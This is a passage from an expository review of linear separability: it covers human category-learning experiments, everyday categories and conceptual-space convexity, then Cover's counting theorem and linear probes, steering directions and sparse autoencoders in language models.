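Boolean complexity also assigns one number to each structure, regardless of the features or the learner's knowledge and goals. So it cannot explain why Type II is easier than Type IV with plain shapes but harder with integral dimensions, or why a story about a disease changes which categories are easier. Later work has moved from the length of one rule to learning over many possible rules. One example is the Rational Rules model, which *Multitask learning over shared subspaces* (Menghi, Kacar and Penny, 2021) describes as a statistical learner that works with logical expressions.

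### Similarity where no short rule exists

Some categories have no rule that people can easily put into words. For example, if striped disks are plotted by bar width and tilt, the boundary between two categories can be a diagonal line. The correct rule then compares a width with an angle, which have no common unit. Psychologists call this an information-integration task, because learners must combine the features before deciding. They contrast it with a rule-based task, such as "wide bars go in A".

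For information-integration tasks, Rosedahl and Ashby (2021), in *A Difficulty Predictor for Perceptual Category Learning*, proposed the Striatal Difficulty Measure (SDM). It is named after the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps people learn from feedback. If d is the distance between two items, their similarity is exp(−d²/γ), and

SDM = (total similarity of all pairs from different categories) / (total similarity of all pairs from the same category)

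This measure is roughly the inverse of the structure ratio, so a higher value means harder categories. It approaches 0 when the categories are very far apart and equals 1 when they overlap completely. The constant γ reflects how broadly neurons in the visual system respond. When γ is large, fairly distant items count as similar. Changing γ did not alter the predicted order of difficulty in any of the four studies that Rosedahl and Ashby used to test the measure.

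Those studies contained 17 category structures, some LS and some NLS. The SDM accounted for 87% of the variation in average error rates, more than any rival measure. The closest rival, the error rate of a simple classifier that gives each item the category of its nearest neighbour, accounted for 83%. The SDM came from a model of learning in the striatum, but Rosedahl and Ashby note that exemplar theory leads to exactly the same sums. The SDM's success therefore does not show whether people recall individual examples or gradually strengthen connections in the brain.

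The SDM puts the six types in the same order as the context model with equal attention, so it makes the same mistake about Type II. Rosedahl and Ashby reply that the measure should not apply to Types I and II, which have simple verbal rules, whereas Types III to VI seem more like information-integration tasks. In their 2022 article, however, they treat the similar error rates on Types III, IV and V as support for Boolean complexity, which they reserve for tasks with a verbal rule. They therefore use the same three types as evidence for both measures. Without an independent way to tell which kind of task people face, it is too easy to excuse a failure of either measure by assigning the task to the other.

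### Straight and curved bands of striped disks

In their 2022 article, Rosedahl and Ashby also report an experiment to separate the effects of linear separability and similarity. They divided 120 students equally among three pairs of categories. In the Short LS pair, each category was a straight band 50 units long and 10 wide, with a gap of 10 units between the bands. The Long LS pair was the same except that its bands were 80 units long. In the NLS pair, the gap had the same width but followed a parabola, so no straight line could separate the categories. In all three conditions, a student who learned the right boundary could classify every disk correctly.

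Rosedahl and Ashby set γ in advance by fitting it to six earlier studies that had used the same kind of disk. They then made the NLS boundary 90 units long, which gave the NLS pair an SDM of 0.574, almost the same as the 0.571 for Short LS. The SDM for Long LS was 0.585, because stretching a band moves its members further apart.

Over the last 100 trials, the Short LS and NLS groups were almost equally accurate, and the Long LS group did clearly worse. To check that verbal rules and guessing had not hidden an effect, Rosedahl and Ashby repeated the analysis with the 75 students whose answers best fitted a non-verbal strategy:

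| Categories | SDM | Students using a non-verbal strategy | Correct in the last 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short LS | 0.571 | 23 | 85% |
| NLS | 0.574 | 29 | 82% |
| Long LS | 0.585 | 23 | 77% |

The most informative result is the eight-percentage-point difference in accuracy between the two LS conditions, which have the same straight boundary. If people were estimating the position of a line, the longer bands should have helped, because points spread along a line fix its angle more precisely. The result fits the idea that people rely on similarity to disks they have already seen, since a new disk in a long band has fewer close neighbours.

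The evidence that linear separability has no effect is less firm. With all the students included, the data were 5.9 times as likely if Short LS and NLS were equally hard as if they differed. Among students with a non-verbal strategy, they were only 2.3 times as likely. The three-point gap between these smaller groups is compatible with anything from an NLS advantage of about two points to an LS advantage of about eight. The match between the conditions also depends on the SDM. The NLS boundary was nearly twice as long as the Short LS one, and only the SDM gives reason to think that its curve made up for the extra length. Rosedahl and Ashby report that the SDM explained 99% of the differences in error rates, but a straight line can easily fit well when there are only three conditions.

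In their second experiment, they rotated the straight bands so that a rule on one feature was enough. The length of the bands then made no difference, although people did worse when the gap was removed. Variation irrelevant to the boundary therefore seems to hurt performance only when people have no simple rule to follow.

Rosedahl and Ashby do not extend their conclusion to categories made by randomly distorting a prototype, such as a pattern of dots. They suggest that people may learn these categories through a perceptual memory system that makes repeated or similar images easier to process. Prototype models describe performance on these categories well. Blair and Homa also used categories of this kind, and they found an advantage for linearly separable ones.

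### Experiments in which a linear boundary seemed to help

Rosedahl and Ashby cite one earlier study that compared LS and NLS categories in a two-category information-integration task. In *Striatal contributions to category learning*, Maddox and Filoteo (2001) taught both kinds to people with Parkinson's disease, which affects the striatum, and to healthy people of similar background. The patients had trouble only with the nonlinear rule. Rosedahl and Ashby count the study as finding NLS categories harder, but object that the best possible accuracy differed between the conditions. The conditions were therefore not matched in a basic respect, because people could have scored lower in one even after learning both rules perfectly.

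Later work from the same laboratory also casts doubt on a general LS advantage. Filoteo and Maddox (2014), in *Procedural-based category learning in patients with Parkinson's disease*, report that healthy people in a 2005 study found the linear task harder than the nonlinear one. The patients in that study again had trouble only with the nonlinear task, so general difficulty cannot explain their problem. In the 2014 experiments, patients learned four categories as well as healthy people did, but struggled when a category was split into separate clusters. The groups had only 10 to 12 people each, but the patients' difficulty may lie in giving the same response to items that look different. Nonlinear categories often require this, but other category structures can too.

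Menghi and colleagues found a larger gap in favour of linear categories while studying how people transfer what they learn from one task to another. Their 80 participants saw two "pies", each with one to five red slices, and predicted sun or rain, then heads or tails. In the linear tasks, the answer depended on which pie had more red slices, or on whether there were more than six in total. In the nonlinear tasks, it depended on whether the two numbers were close, or on whether their total was close to six. People were right 73.5% of the time on the linear tasks and 58.9% on the nonlinear ones. Feedback was partly random, so the best possible scores were 93% and 95%, respectively.

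Everyone did the linear task second, after 250 trials with the same pies, and Menghi and colleagues acknowledge that practice could explain the gap. The tasks also differed in how well a simple rule worked. Menghi and colleagues summarise one nonlinear task as "choose sun if the pies have equal numbers of slices". Under the probabilities they used, sun was also the better choice when the numbers differed by one, so someone who followed the simple rule would have been right only about 69% of the time. In the linear task, the simple rule of choosing heads if there are more slices on the left comes close to the best possible score. The best possible score was the same in both tasks, but that does not make up for these differences. Menghi and colleagues also did not match the categories on similarity.

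*Exemplar models can't see the forest for the trees* (Conaway and Kurtz, 2015), a one-page abstract, provides the best-matched evidence for a linear advantage. It compared three category structures, each with eight examples on a nine-by-nine grid. All three required attention to both features and had matched distances within and between categories. A diagonal line separated the categories in one structure, but no straight line could separate them in the other two. People learned the diagonal structure significantly better and also generalised it better to new items, though the abstract gives no accuracy figures.

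The strength of this evidence depends on what "matched" means. If the structures had the same full set of distances, the SDM would be the same for all three, and the result would contradict it. If only the average distances were the same, the similarities could still differ, because one very close item can count for more than two moderately close ones. Conaway and Kurtz say ALCOVE must learn all three structures at the same speed because the distances are matched, which suggests that the full sets were the same.

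Even then, the result could be explained without assuming that people prefer straight boundaries. DIVA, the network that classifies items by how well it can reconstruct their features, accounted well for the diagonal advantage. It also reproduced the advantage for the NLS categories in the replication of Medin and Schwanenflugel's experiment.

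## Whether everyday categories are linearly separable

Everyday categories provide different evidence from laboratory ones because no experimenter designed them. Most could be linearly separable (LS) even if people learned non-linearly separable (NLS) ones just as well, since the things people name may already fall into clusters. Eleanor Rosch thought they do. She saw categories as reflecting bundles of attributes that go together in the world (*The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, 2026). For example, feathers, beaks and wings usually occur together, as do fins and gills, so almost any way of learning would produce LS categories of birds and fish.

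An everyday category that is not linearly separable would be more informative, because it would show that people can acquire and pass on a category even when no weighted sum of features distinguishes its members from nonmembers. It would not show that they learned it as quickly as a linearly separable one.

### Thirteen pairs of related categories

In 2004 Wim Ruts, Gert Storms and James Hampton tested 13 pairs of broad categories that Flemish speakers use. They chose related pairs because unrelated categories, such as vehicles and sewing gear, would be too easy to separate. Eight pairs were natural kinds, such as fish and mammals, and five were artefacts, such as kitchen utensils and tableware.

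Participants listed as many members and features of each category as they could, producing between 48 and 85 members per pair of categories. Four or eight other people then filled in a table for each pair, marking whether each feature applied to each member. Ruts and colleagues treated two members as similar if their rows in the table were highly correlated. They used these similarities to make maps in two, three, four and five dimensions, placing similar members close together. They then used logistic regression to fit a straight boundary between the two categories on each map. This method finds a straight boundary that sorts every member correctly if one exists.

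Seven of the eight natural-kind pairs were perfectly separable on every map, and the eighth, fruits and vegetables, needed five dimensions. No artefact pair was perfectly separable on any map, though most came close, with at least 85% of items on the correct side in two dimensions and 95% in five. Kitchen utensils and tableware were the hardest pair to separate. In two dimensions, the boundary sorted only 73% of them correctly, compared with 57% for calling everything a kitchen utensil. On all four maps, the corkscrew and the knife, which people had listed as tableware, fell among the kitchen utensils, and the oven glove, listed as a kitchen utensil, fell on the tableware side. Rhubarb, listed as a fruit, fell among the vegetables on three of the four maps.

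Some artefacts belong to two categories at once. A bucket, for instance, is useful for both cleaning and gardening. But the artefact pairs still failed when Ruts and colleagues removed every item that people had listed under both categories. In a second experiment, 11 new participants had to choose one of the two categories for each item. The majority's choices gave much the same results as before, except that vehicles and construction machines became separable in four and five dimensions. The table shows how many of the 11 participants sorted the items in a way that the fitted boundary could not fully match:

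| Pair | Two dimensions | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Toiletry, sewing gear | 11 | 11 |
| Cleaning utensils, garden utensils | 11 | 11 |
| Kitchen utensils, tableware | 11 | 11 |
| Clothing, accessories | 11 | 10 |
| Vehicles, construction machines | 7 | 6 |
| Fruits, vegetables | 10 | 4 |
| Fish, mammals | 8 | 4 |
| Trees, flowers | 7 | 1 |
| Insects, birds | 4 | 0 |
| Insects, fish | 3 | 0 |
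| Insects, mammals | 1 | 0 |
| Birds, mammals | 1 | 0 |
| Fish, birds | 0 | 0 |

Many of the errors on natural kinds were individual slips, such as calling a catfish a mammal. Whales were a more serious problem. They had caused no trouble in the first experiment because people mostly listed the whale as a fish (its Flemish name, "walvis", contains the word for fish). But when participants had to choose, some called the sperm whale a mammal, although its features placed it among the fish.

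Ruts and colleagues tested whether a map with five dimensions is flexible enough to fit any classification. For each of 11 pairs of categories, they divided the items at random 225 times, keeping the categories the same size. No random division was as close to separable as the real one, and the gap was usually about 25 percentage points or more. So the maps cannot fit every classification, but any categories whose members resemble one another would be closer to separable than random ones, however people had learned them.

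The features probably made separation easier too. Participants had listed them with the category names in mind, and a feature such as having feathers can separate birds from mammals almost on its own. The success with natural kinds is therefore weaker evidence for linear separability than it seems. The artefact failures are harder to dismiss, because those maps had the same advantage.

### Bottles, jars and cans

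Ruts and colleagues used words as their items, and each word covers many different objects. Some spoons may be better examples of kitchen utensils and others of tableware, and treating "spoon" as a single item hides this. Barbara Malt and four colleagues avoided the problem in a 1999 study, *Knowing versus naming*, by asking speakers of different languages to name pictures of individual containers. Across languages, speakers largely agreed on which containers were similar but grouped them under names very differently. On a two-dimensional map of similarity, straight lines could not separate the containers with one name from those with another.

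The disagreement between languages is compatible with prototype models, since two languages could divide the same map with different straight lines. It does suggest that the objects don't form clusters so obvious that every language has to follow them. The stronger evidence against these models is that straight lines fail to separate the categories within a language.

This failure is also unexpected on Rosch's account, because "bottle" and "jar" are basic-level names. Rosch distinguished basic-level categories, such as "chair", from broader ones, such as "furniture". Members of a basic-level category share many features and differ clearly from members of neighbouring categories, whereas pieces of furniture share so few concrete features that a single prototype summarises them badly. Tableware might be a poor test of prototype theory for the same reason. The main weakness of the 1999 result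 is the map. Van Rensbergen, Ameel and colleagues, in *Using Support Vector Machines to Determine Linear Separability*, note that Malt and colleagues judged separability by visual inspection, and a third dimension might have separated some of the names.

### Natural properties as convex regions

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors has proposed as a general law that natural properties occupy convex regions of their domains. A domain is a set of dimensions that people perceive together, such as the hue, saturation and brightness of a colour. Because the region for green is convex, every shade between two green shades is also green. In his theory, everyday concepts such as "apple" combine regions from several domains, including colour, shape and taste.

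A flat boundary can always separate two convex regions that do not overlap, so if Gärdenfors is right that natural properties are convex, any two non-overlapping properties in the same domain are linearly separable. But linearly separable categories need not be convex. A crescent-shaped category, for example, is not convex but may still be linearly separable from a category far away.

One reason to expect convex regions is that people may assign each item to the nearest prototype. Suppose a domain has several prototypes, and let p and q be any two of them. As in the case of two categories, a point x is closer to p than to q if

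2(p − q)·x > |p|² − |q|²

or w·x > t for short. Now take two points x and y that both belong to p's category, and a point z between them, so that z = λx + (1 − λ)y for some λ between 0 and 1. Then

w·z = λ(w·x) + (1 − λ)(w·y) > t

because an average of two numbers above t is also above t. So z is closer to p than to q. The same argument applies to every other prototype, which means that z belongs to p's category and the category is convex. The prototypes thus divide the whole domain into convex cells, with a flat boundary between any two neighbours. Mathematicians call this a Voronoi tessellation. It would also save memory, since a person would need to remember only the prototypes to work out where any new item belongs.

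### When the nearest prototype gives other shapes

The proof assumes that distance is measured in a straight line and in the same way for every category. Hernández-Conde argues in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that neither assumption can be relied on.

For features that people perceive separately, such as size and colour, psychologists often measure distance by adding up the differences on each dimension. If two prototypes lie at (0, 0) and (8, 4), the point (1, 8) is 9 units from the first prototype and 11 from the second, while the point (5, 0) is 5 from the first and 7 from the second, so both points belong to the first category. But (3, 4), which lies halfway between these two points, is 7 units from the first prototype and only 5 from the second, so it belongs to the second category, which means the first category is not convex.

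Unequal weighting can make categories linearly inseparable even on a single dimension. Suppose category A has its prototype at 0 and category B at 3, and distances from A's prototype count double because its members vary less. Category A then covers everything between −3 and 1, and category B covers everything on either side, so no single cutoff separates them. Categories with different amounts of variation can have a curved boundary for the same reason.

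Hernández-Conde also argues that convex properties can combine into non-convex concepts. The concept "child" is an example. *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces*, the abstract of a talk, describes two ways to draw it on a graph of age and height. A convex region would include impossible children, such as a one-year-old who is 1.5 metres tall. A region that follows the actual relation between age and height leaves them out, but is not convex. The difference hardly matters for sorting real people, because no such children exist. It matters more if the region is meant to describe what people know about children.

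Gärdenfors (2019), in *Convexity Is an Empirical Law in the Theory of Conceptual Spaces*, replied that prototype theory alone does not specify a geometry. Convexity follows from prototypes only once the theorist has defined a space and located the prototypes in it. The counterexamples therefore show that having prototypes does not logically imply convexity, but they do not establish whether most everyday properties are in fact convex.

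### Colour words

Colour is the best domain for testing the proposal because researchers can map colours independently of the categories. In the CIELAB colour space, the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look to people. In 2010 Gerhard Jäger used this space to analyse colour names from the World Color Survey, a large dataset covering many languages, and found that the categories were convex. Colours also shade into one another without gaps, so ready-made clusters are a less obvious explanation for this convexity than they are for categories such as birds and fish.

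*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) describes artificial systems that divide colours by hue alone. These systems were convex by design but did not resemble the ones people use. Convexity may therefore be necessary for a human-like set of colour words without being sufficient.

Ease of learning could explain why colour words are convex. In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) describe their 2020 experiment, in which they trained neural networks on many artificial systems of seven colour categories. They measured each category's convexity as the share it filled of the smallest convex region around it. The more convex the system, the better the networks classified colours they had not seen in training, even after controlling for linear separability. They also cite 2019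 studies in which human adults and baboons learned convex rules more easily than non-convex ones.

Convex categories could also spread because they help people understand one another, even if each person could learn other shapes just as easily. In 2007, Jäger and Robert van Rooij analysed a game in which a sender sees a colour and sends one of a fixed number of words, and a receiver guesses the colour. Both score higher the closer the guess is. Jäger and van Rooij proved that the game has a stable solution in which the words divide the colours into the convex cells of a Voronoi tessellation. If the receiver answers each word with a single typical colour, the sender does best to choose the word whose typical colour is nearest to the one seen.

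### What the boundaries imply about independent-cue models

Independent-cue models, including prototype models, need a straight boundary, so each everyday category that lacks one counts against them. Categories with a straight boundary support these models only weakly, because exemplar models can produce straight boundaries too. Fruits and vegetables, for example, are nearly linearly separable. But when, in 2002, Tim Smits, Storms and two colleagues studied how people classify unfamiliar exotic plant foods, the best predictor was similarity to the nearest familiar example rather than to a category's prototype.

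The failures are also less decisive than they seem, because Ruts and colleagues looked for boundaries on maps of similarity, which compress dozens of features into a few dimensions. Independent-cue models add up the features themselves, and a category could be linearly separable in the full list of features but not after the compression.

Van Rensbergen and colleagues avoided the compression by applying a linear classifier directly to the features. With 30 to 51 features per pair, some of the six natural-kind pairs were separable, but none of the five artefact pairs were. With much longer lists (764 features for 129 animals and 1,295 for 166 artefacts), most of the artefact categories became separable as well. Among the animals, only fish and mammals could not be separated.

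The longer lists may have captured what people know about artefacts, but adding dimensions makes any categories easier to separate. With several times more features than items, a flat boundary can fit almost any division of the items used to find it. The classifier still made errors between fish and mammals, which suggests that the test was stricter, such as classifying items it had not seen. Its success would then depend partly on how well it generalises from the examples. Comparing its results directly with those of Ruts and colleagues is therefore risky, because they asked only whether a boundary fitted the items on the map.

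Similarity ratings gave mixed results too. Van Rensbergen and colleagues trained a classifier on them to predict the names that English and Dutch speakers gave to 24 video clips of people or things moving. The classifier was correct up to 95% of the time in English and 80% in Dutch, but only some of the names in each language were linearly separable.

The evidence from everyday categories suggests that a weighted sum of features describes many categories of living things well and many categories of artefacts imperfectly. Whether the imperfect fit refutes independent-cue models depends on which features people use. A table knife looks and works much like a kitchen knife, so a map based on overall resemblance will place them close together. But if people give enough weight to whether something belongs on a laid table, a straight boundary may separate the two.

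## Separable in which space: stimulus features, human perception and network activations

The same categories can be linearly separable (LS) in one set of coordinates and non-linearly separable (NLS) in another. For example, whether Van Rensbergen and colleagues could separate artefact categories depended on how many features they used. A claim that people find LS categories easier to learn is therefore incomplete until it specifies the coordinates, which might be the features an experimenter varied, the dimensions people perceive, or the activity of neurons in the brain. For artificial networks, the coordinates are usually the activations of the units in one layer.

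### How an extra coordinate changes separability

The combined feature "both large and red" made XOR separable for the coloured squares. If each feature has the value +1 or −1, the product of the two works even better. XOR then puts (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in category A and (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in B, and the product is −1 for both A items and +1 for both B items. With this product as a third coordinate, the items become

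- A: (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1)
- B: (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1)

A threshold of 0 on the third coordinate now separates the categories, so XOR is linearly separable in this space, and a rule on that single feature is enough to classify every item.

The same method can straighten curved boundaries. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, describes how squares and products of the original coordinates turn spheres and other curved surfaces into flat ones. "Medium-sized" is a simple example. If it means within a distance r of some middle size m, its members satisfy (x − m)² < r², which multiplies out to

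x² − 2mx < r² − m²

This compares a weighted sum of x² and x with a threshold, so the category becomes LS once size squared is a second coordinate.

With three binary features, adding four products of the features as coordinates makes every category LS. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight shapes in the experiments of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, and only 14 are LS in the original features, namely the six versions of Type I and the eight versions of Type IV. Adding the product of each pair of features raises the number to 68. The other two are the versions of Type VI, in which membership depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. They become LS when the product of all three features is added.

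Rotating, stretching or shearing a space does not affect whether categories are linearly separable, because adjusting the weights to match gives each item the same score as before. Separability can change only when the new coordinates are nonlinear functions of the old ones, or when the change discards information, as when Ruts and colleagues compressed dozens of features into a map.

### Cover's count

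With enough coordinates, any categories become separable. Cover's report includes a formula for how quickly this happens, which several mathematicians had already proved in other forms. Take N points in d dimensions and label each one A or B, which allows 2ᴺ different labellings. If the points are in general position, the number of labellings that a weighted sum and a threshold can reproduce is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

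where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. General position means that the points do not line up by coincidence. In a plane, for instance, no three of them lie on one line.

For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that are not linearly separable are XOR and its reverse. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, they are the two that put the inner point in one class and the other three points in the other.

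*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives the proof in a page, adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one separable labelling that includes the new point. It extends to two if the boundary can pass through the new point, because a slight shift either way then puts that point in A or in B. A boundary that must pass through a given point has one less dimension in which to vary, so the number of these extra labellings equals the count for the old points in d − 1 dimensions. For example, three points have eight separable labellings in a plane and six on a line, so four points in a plane have 8 + 6 = 14.

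When N is at most d + 1, the sum includes every term and the total is 2ᴺ, so every labelling is separable. When N is 2(d + 1), exactly half are. Reed and Marks (1999) explain in *Neural Smithing* that the change becomes abrupt in high dimensions, where almost all labellings are separable below 2(d + 1) points and almost none are above it.

Laboratory stimuli often break the assumption of general position. The eight shapes with three features are the corners of a cube, so four lie on each face. The formula gives 128 separable labellings out of 256, but only 104 are separable.

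The number of dimensions matters most for artificial networks, because their layers have so many units. A thousand examples in general position in a layer with 4,096 units are linearly separable under any labels, even labels chosen by coin toss. Perfect accuracy on the examples used to fit the boundary is therefore not evidence that the layer represents a concept. Only accuracy on new examples can provide that evidence, because a boundary fitted to coin tosses will be right about half the time on those.

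Cover also calculated how often a new point is ambiguous, meaning that some boundaries that fit the training examples put it in A and others put it in B. If all separable labellings are equally likely and there are many dimensions, almost every new point is ambiguous until there are about two training examples per dimension. With three per dimension, about half of new points are ambiguous, and with eleven, about a tenth.

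Learning a real concept usually takes fewer examples than this. As Reed and Marks point out, the calculation assumes random labels, whereas a real item's position is often related to its category. If two categories form compact clusters far apart, a boundary learned from a few examples may classify thousands of new ones correctly.

### What people perceive

Experimenters define a category structure by the features they vary, but people may perceive the items in terms of different features. Roark, Plaut and Holt note in *A Neural Network Model of the Effect of Prior Experience with Regularities* that research on category learning has paid less attention to the nature of the perceived dimensions than to how categories are arranged along them.

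*Linear and Non-Linear Visual Feature Learning in Rat and Humans* reports an experiment with figures made of a vertical bar and two arms, one on the left and one on the right, each near the top or the bottom. In one task, the correct answer depended only on the height of the right arm. In the other, it depended on whether the two arms were at the same height, which is an XOR rule. The second task is not linearly separable in pixels, and it remained too hard for a perceptron even when it was given the output of a model of the brain's first stage of visual processing.

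People needed an average of 47 trials to learn the one-arm task and 24 to learn the XOR task. This reverses the usual order of difficulty for simple shapes, where a rule on one feature is easier than XOR. All six rats trained on the one-arm task learned it, but none of the six trained on the XOR task did.

This is probably because figures with arms at equal heights are symmetrical, and people notice symmetry at once. If symmetry is one of the coordinates, the XOR task becomes a rule on a single feature, and the nonlinear step happens in perception before any learning starts. But nobody measured what these participants perceived, and they could also have learned the task by putting the rule into words.

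### Neurons that respond to combinations

The brain has cells that could provide such extra coordinates. Some neurons in the visual system respond mainly to colour, others mainly to the orientation of lines, and some to both, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Mixed selectivity helps with XOR only if the neuron combines the features nonlinearly. For example, a neuron that responds only to red lines tilted clockwise has nonlinear mixed selectivity and supplies a new coordinate, much like the product of two features. A neuron whose activity is a weighted sum of colour and orientation does not help, because a later weighted sum could compute the same thing without it.

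Karami and Schwiedrzik (2024), in *Visual perceptual learning of feature conjunctions leverages non-linear mixed selectivity*, looked for signs that people learn combinations of features using neurons that respond to those combinations. In the two main experiments, 37 people practised for four days with striped patches shown for a fifth of a second. Each patch was reddish or purplish, and its stripes tilted slightly clockwise or anticlockwise from the diagonal. Participants reported colour and tilt together by looking at one of four targets. They could do this by judging each feature separately, so the task did not require such neurons.

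The two experiments differed only in feedback. One group was told only whether the whole answer was right, and the other was told whether the colour and the tilt were each right. Karami and Schwiedrzik reasoned that separate feedback would train neurons for single features but give neurons for combinations a confusing signal whenever only one feature was right. Although the whole-answer group received less information, it learned more and faster, even when answers were scored on colour or tilt alone. In a statistical model of the answers, the product of colour and tilt also became more important with practice in this group than in the other.

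Neurons that respond to single features also seem to have contributed to the learning. When the patches moved to a nearby part of the screen, participants kept more of their improvement on colour than on tilt. If all the learning had taken place in one set of neurons that respond to combinations of features, both improvements should have carried over equally.

About nine months later, six people from each group returned for an XOR task with the same patches. They had to look right for red clockwise and purple anticlockwise patches, and left for the other two combinations. On a scale where 0 means no learning carried over from the original task and 1 means all of it did, the group with the simpler feedback scored 0.55 and the group with separate feedback scored 0.46, a difference that chance could explain. Both groups answered more slowly than in the original task, but the separate-feedback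 group slowed down more. Karami and Schwiedrzik conclude that this group had to solve the XOR task in a slower way, without neurons for combinations.

The conclusion goes well beyond the data. The reaction-time comparison has a tiny p-value partly because it uses 36 values per person for each task, from only 12 people. The experiments also recorded behaviour, not neural activity. The results are compatible with the idea that training gives people new coordinates, but the experiments did not measure them.

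### Three claims about a direction

Researchers can measure an artificial network's activations directly. Each unit typically computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function, so later layers can respond to combinations of features. A concept that is not linearly separable in pixels or words may therefore be linearly separable in a layer's activations. If h is the list of activations for some input, a linear direction is a vector v in activation space along which h varies with the concept. The projection v·h measures how far h lies along v.

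People who say that a network has a direction for a concept may mean any of three things:

- **Reading:** a linear probe can tell from the activations of new examples whether the concept applies.
- **One dimension:** the activations vary with the concept along a single line, so the projection rises steadily as the concept applies more strongly.
- **Steering:** adding a multiple of v to the activations changes the network's output as the concept would.

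The linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, covers all of these. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states it as a claim about steadily rising projections. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an influential definition by Park and colleagues, in which moving along an attribute's direction makes that attribute more probable.

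A direction that is good for reading a concept from a network's activations may be bad for steering that concept. Suppose a layer has two units, and its activations are (c, c + n), where c is the strength of the concept and n is something irrelevant. The first unit alone gives c, so the best probe has weights (1, 0). But raising c by 1 without changing n requires adding (1, 1). Adding the probe's weights would raise c by 1 but also lower n by 1. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that probes and steering vectors are different mathematical objects, although researchers store both as lists of numbers of the same length. Stretching or shearing activation space changes the two in different ways, so converting one into the other requires an assumption about how to measure lengths and angles.

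Park and colleagues proposed such an assumption in 2023. They defined a "causal inner product", a way of measuring angles under which reading and steering directions coincide, and found directions in the language model LLaMA 2 for differences such as male versus female or English versus French. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mathematics applies only to the last layer, just before the model computes probabilities for the next word. Most experiments find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why.

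Park and colleagues also reported that the directions for unrelated concepts were at right angles, but later work weakened this evidence. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are typically within about a degree of a right angle anyway.

### How researchers find directions

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects activations for examples with and without a concept, fits a weighted sum and a threshold that separate them, and tests the result on new examples. The weights can serve as the concept's direction. Tětková and colleagues describe such a scheme for image networks.

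A simpler method subtracts the average activations for examples without the concept, b, from the average for examples with it, a. The resulting direction, a − b, gives the weights of a prototype model, apart from a factor of 2, so assigning each new example to the nearer average amounts to using a prototype model in activation space. A trained probe can use any flat boundary, so it can separate some linearly separable categories that the nearer-average rule can't.

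Both methods require the researcher to choose the concept first. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for directions without labels, by learning to rebuild activations from a small number of parts. It multiplies the activations x by a matrix E and sets negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU. This gives a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero. A second matrix D then turns the list back into activations. In the version that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, describe, training minimises the total over many inputs of

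|x − D·ReLU(Ex)|² + λ × (number of non-zero features)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In practice, researchers replace the count with a smoother penalty because the count is unsuitable for gradual training. Each column of D is a direction, which researchers interpret by examining the inputs that activate it. One direction found this way in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model write about the bridge.

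The autoencoder method assumes that activations are sums of a few directions. If the network represents some concept in another way, the autoencoder will still produce directions, but there may be no single direction that corresponds to the concept.

### What a successful probe shows

A probe's success can depend on how the researcher describes the concept. Lee and colleagues recount experiments from 2023 on a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, but accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

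A disc's colour is the XOR of who owns it and whose turn it is. The disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player about to move is white. Neither ownership nor turn alone reveals the colour. Ownership was easy to read from the network's activations with a weighted sum, but colour was not.

Language models seem to linearly represent the XORs of many pairs of features. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a blog post from January 2024, Sam Marks tested Rohin Shah's claim that if a language model linearly represents two features, it will also linearly represent their XOR, even when the XOR has no obvious use. Marks found the claim so implausible that the experiments began as an attempt to refute it, but the results supported it.

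A weighted sum of a and b can separate "a and b" or "a or b", but XOR needs a further coordinate, which may arise by accident. Suppose a unit responds to both features but its activation cannot exceed 1, so it gives 1 if either or both are present. Doubling its activation and subtracting a and b gives the XOR. A commenter on the post similarly suggested that units that take part in several computations saturate, so their response to one feature depends on whether another is present. If so, being able to read an XOR from the activations may show only that the features interfere with each other, not that the network has learned the combination as a concept.

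Readable XORs also make probes less reliable on new kinds of data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect true statements using only English sentences. For these sentences, "true" and "either true or in French, but not both" have identical labels, so the probe might learn either concept or a mixture. On French sentences, a probe that learned the XOR would be wrong every time, and an equal mixture could be no better than chance. Testing on new English sentences would not reveal the problem. Probes often work on new kinds of data, perhaps because the basic features vary more strongly than their XORs, but Marks notes that it is not obvious why they should.

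### Days of the week

A concept can also be readable without lying along one dimension. Engels and colleagues searched for such concepts in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders. They looked for groups that do not split into parts that vary independently or into parts that never occur together. In both models, they found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle, and the months around another.

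Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly, and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. The researchers then moved the model's position on the circle from one day or month to another and replaced the rest of the activations with their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing all the activations with those from a question about the other day or month.

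No single direction can represent "later in the week" on a circle, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. Engels and colleagues still regard the representation as linear in one sense, because the circle lies in a plane. The circle is evidence against the idea that every concept has one dimension, but it doesn't rule out reading the day with a linear probe.

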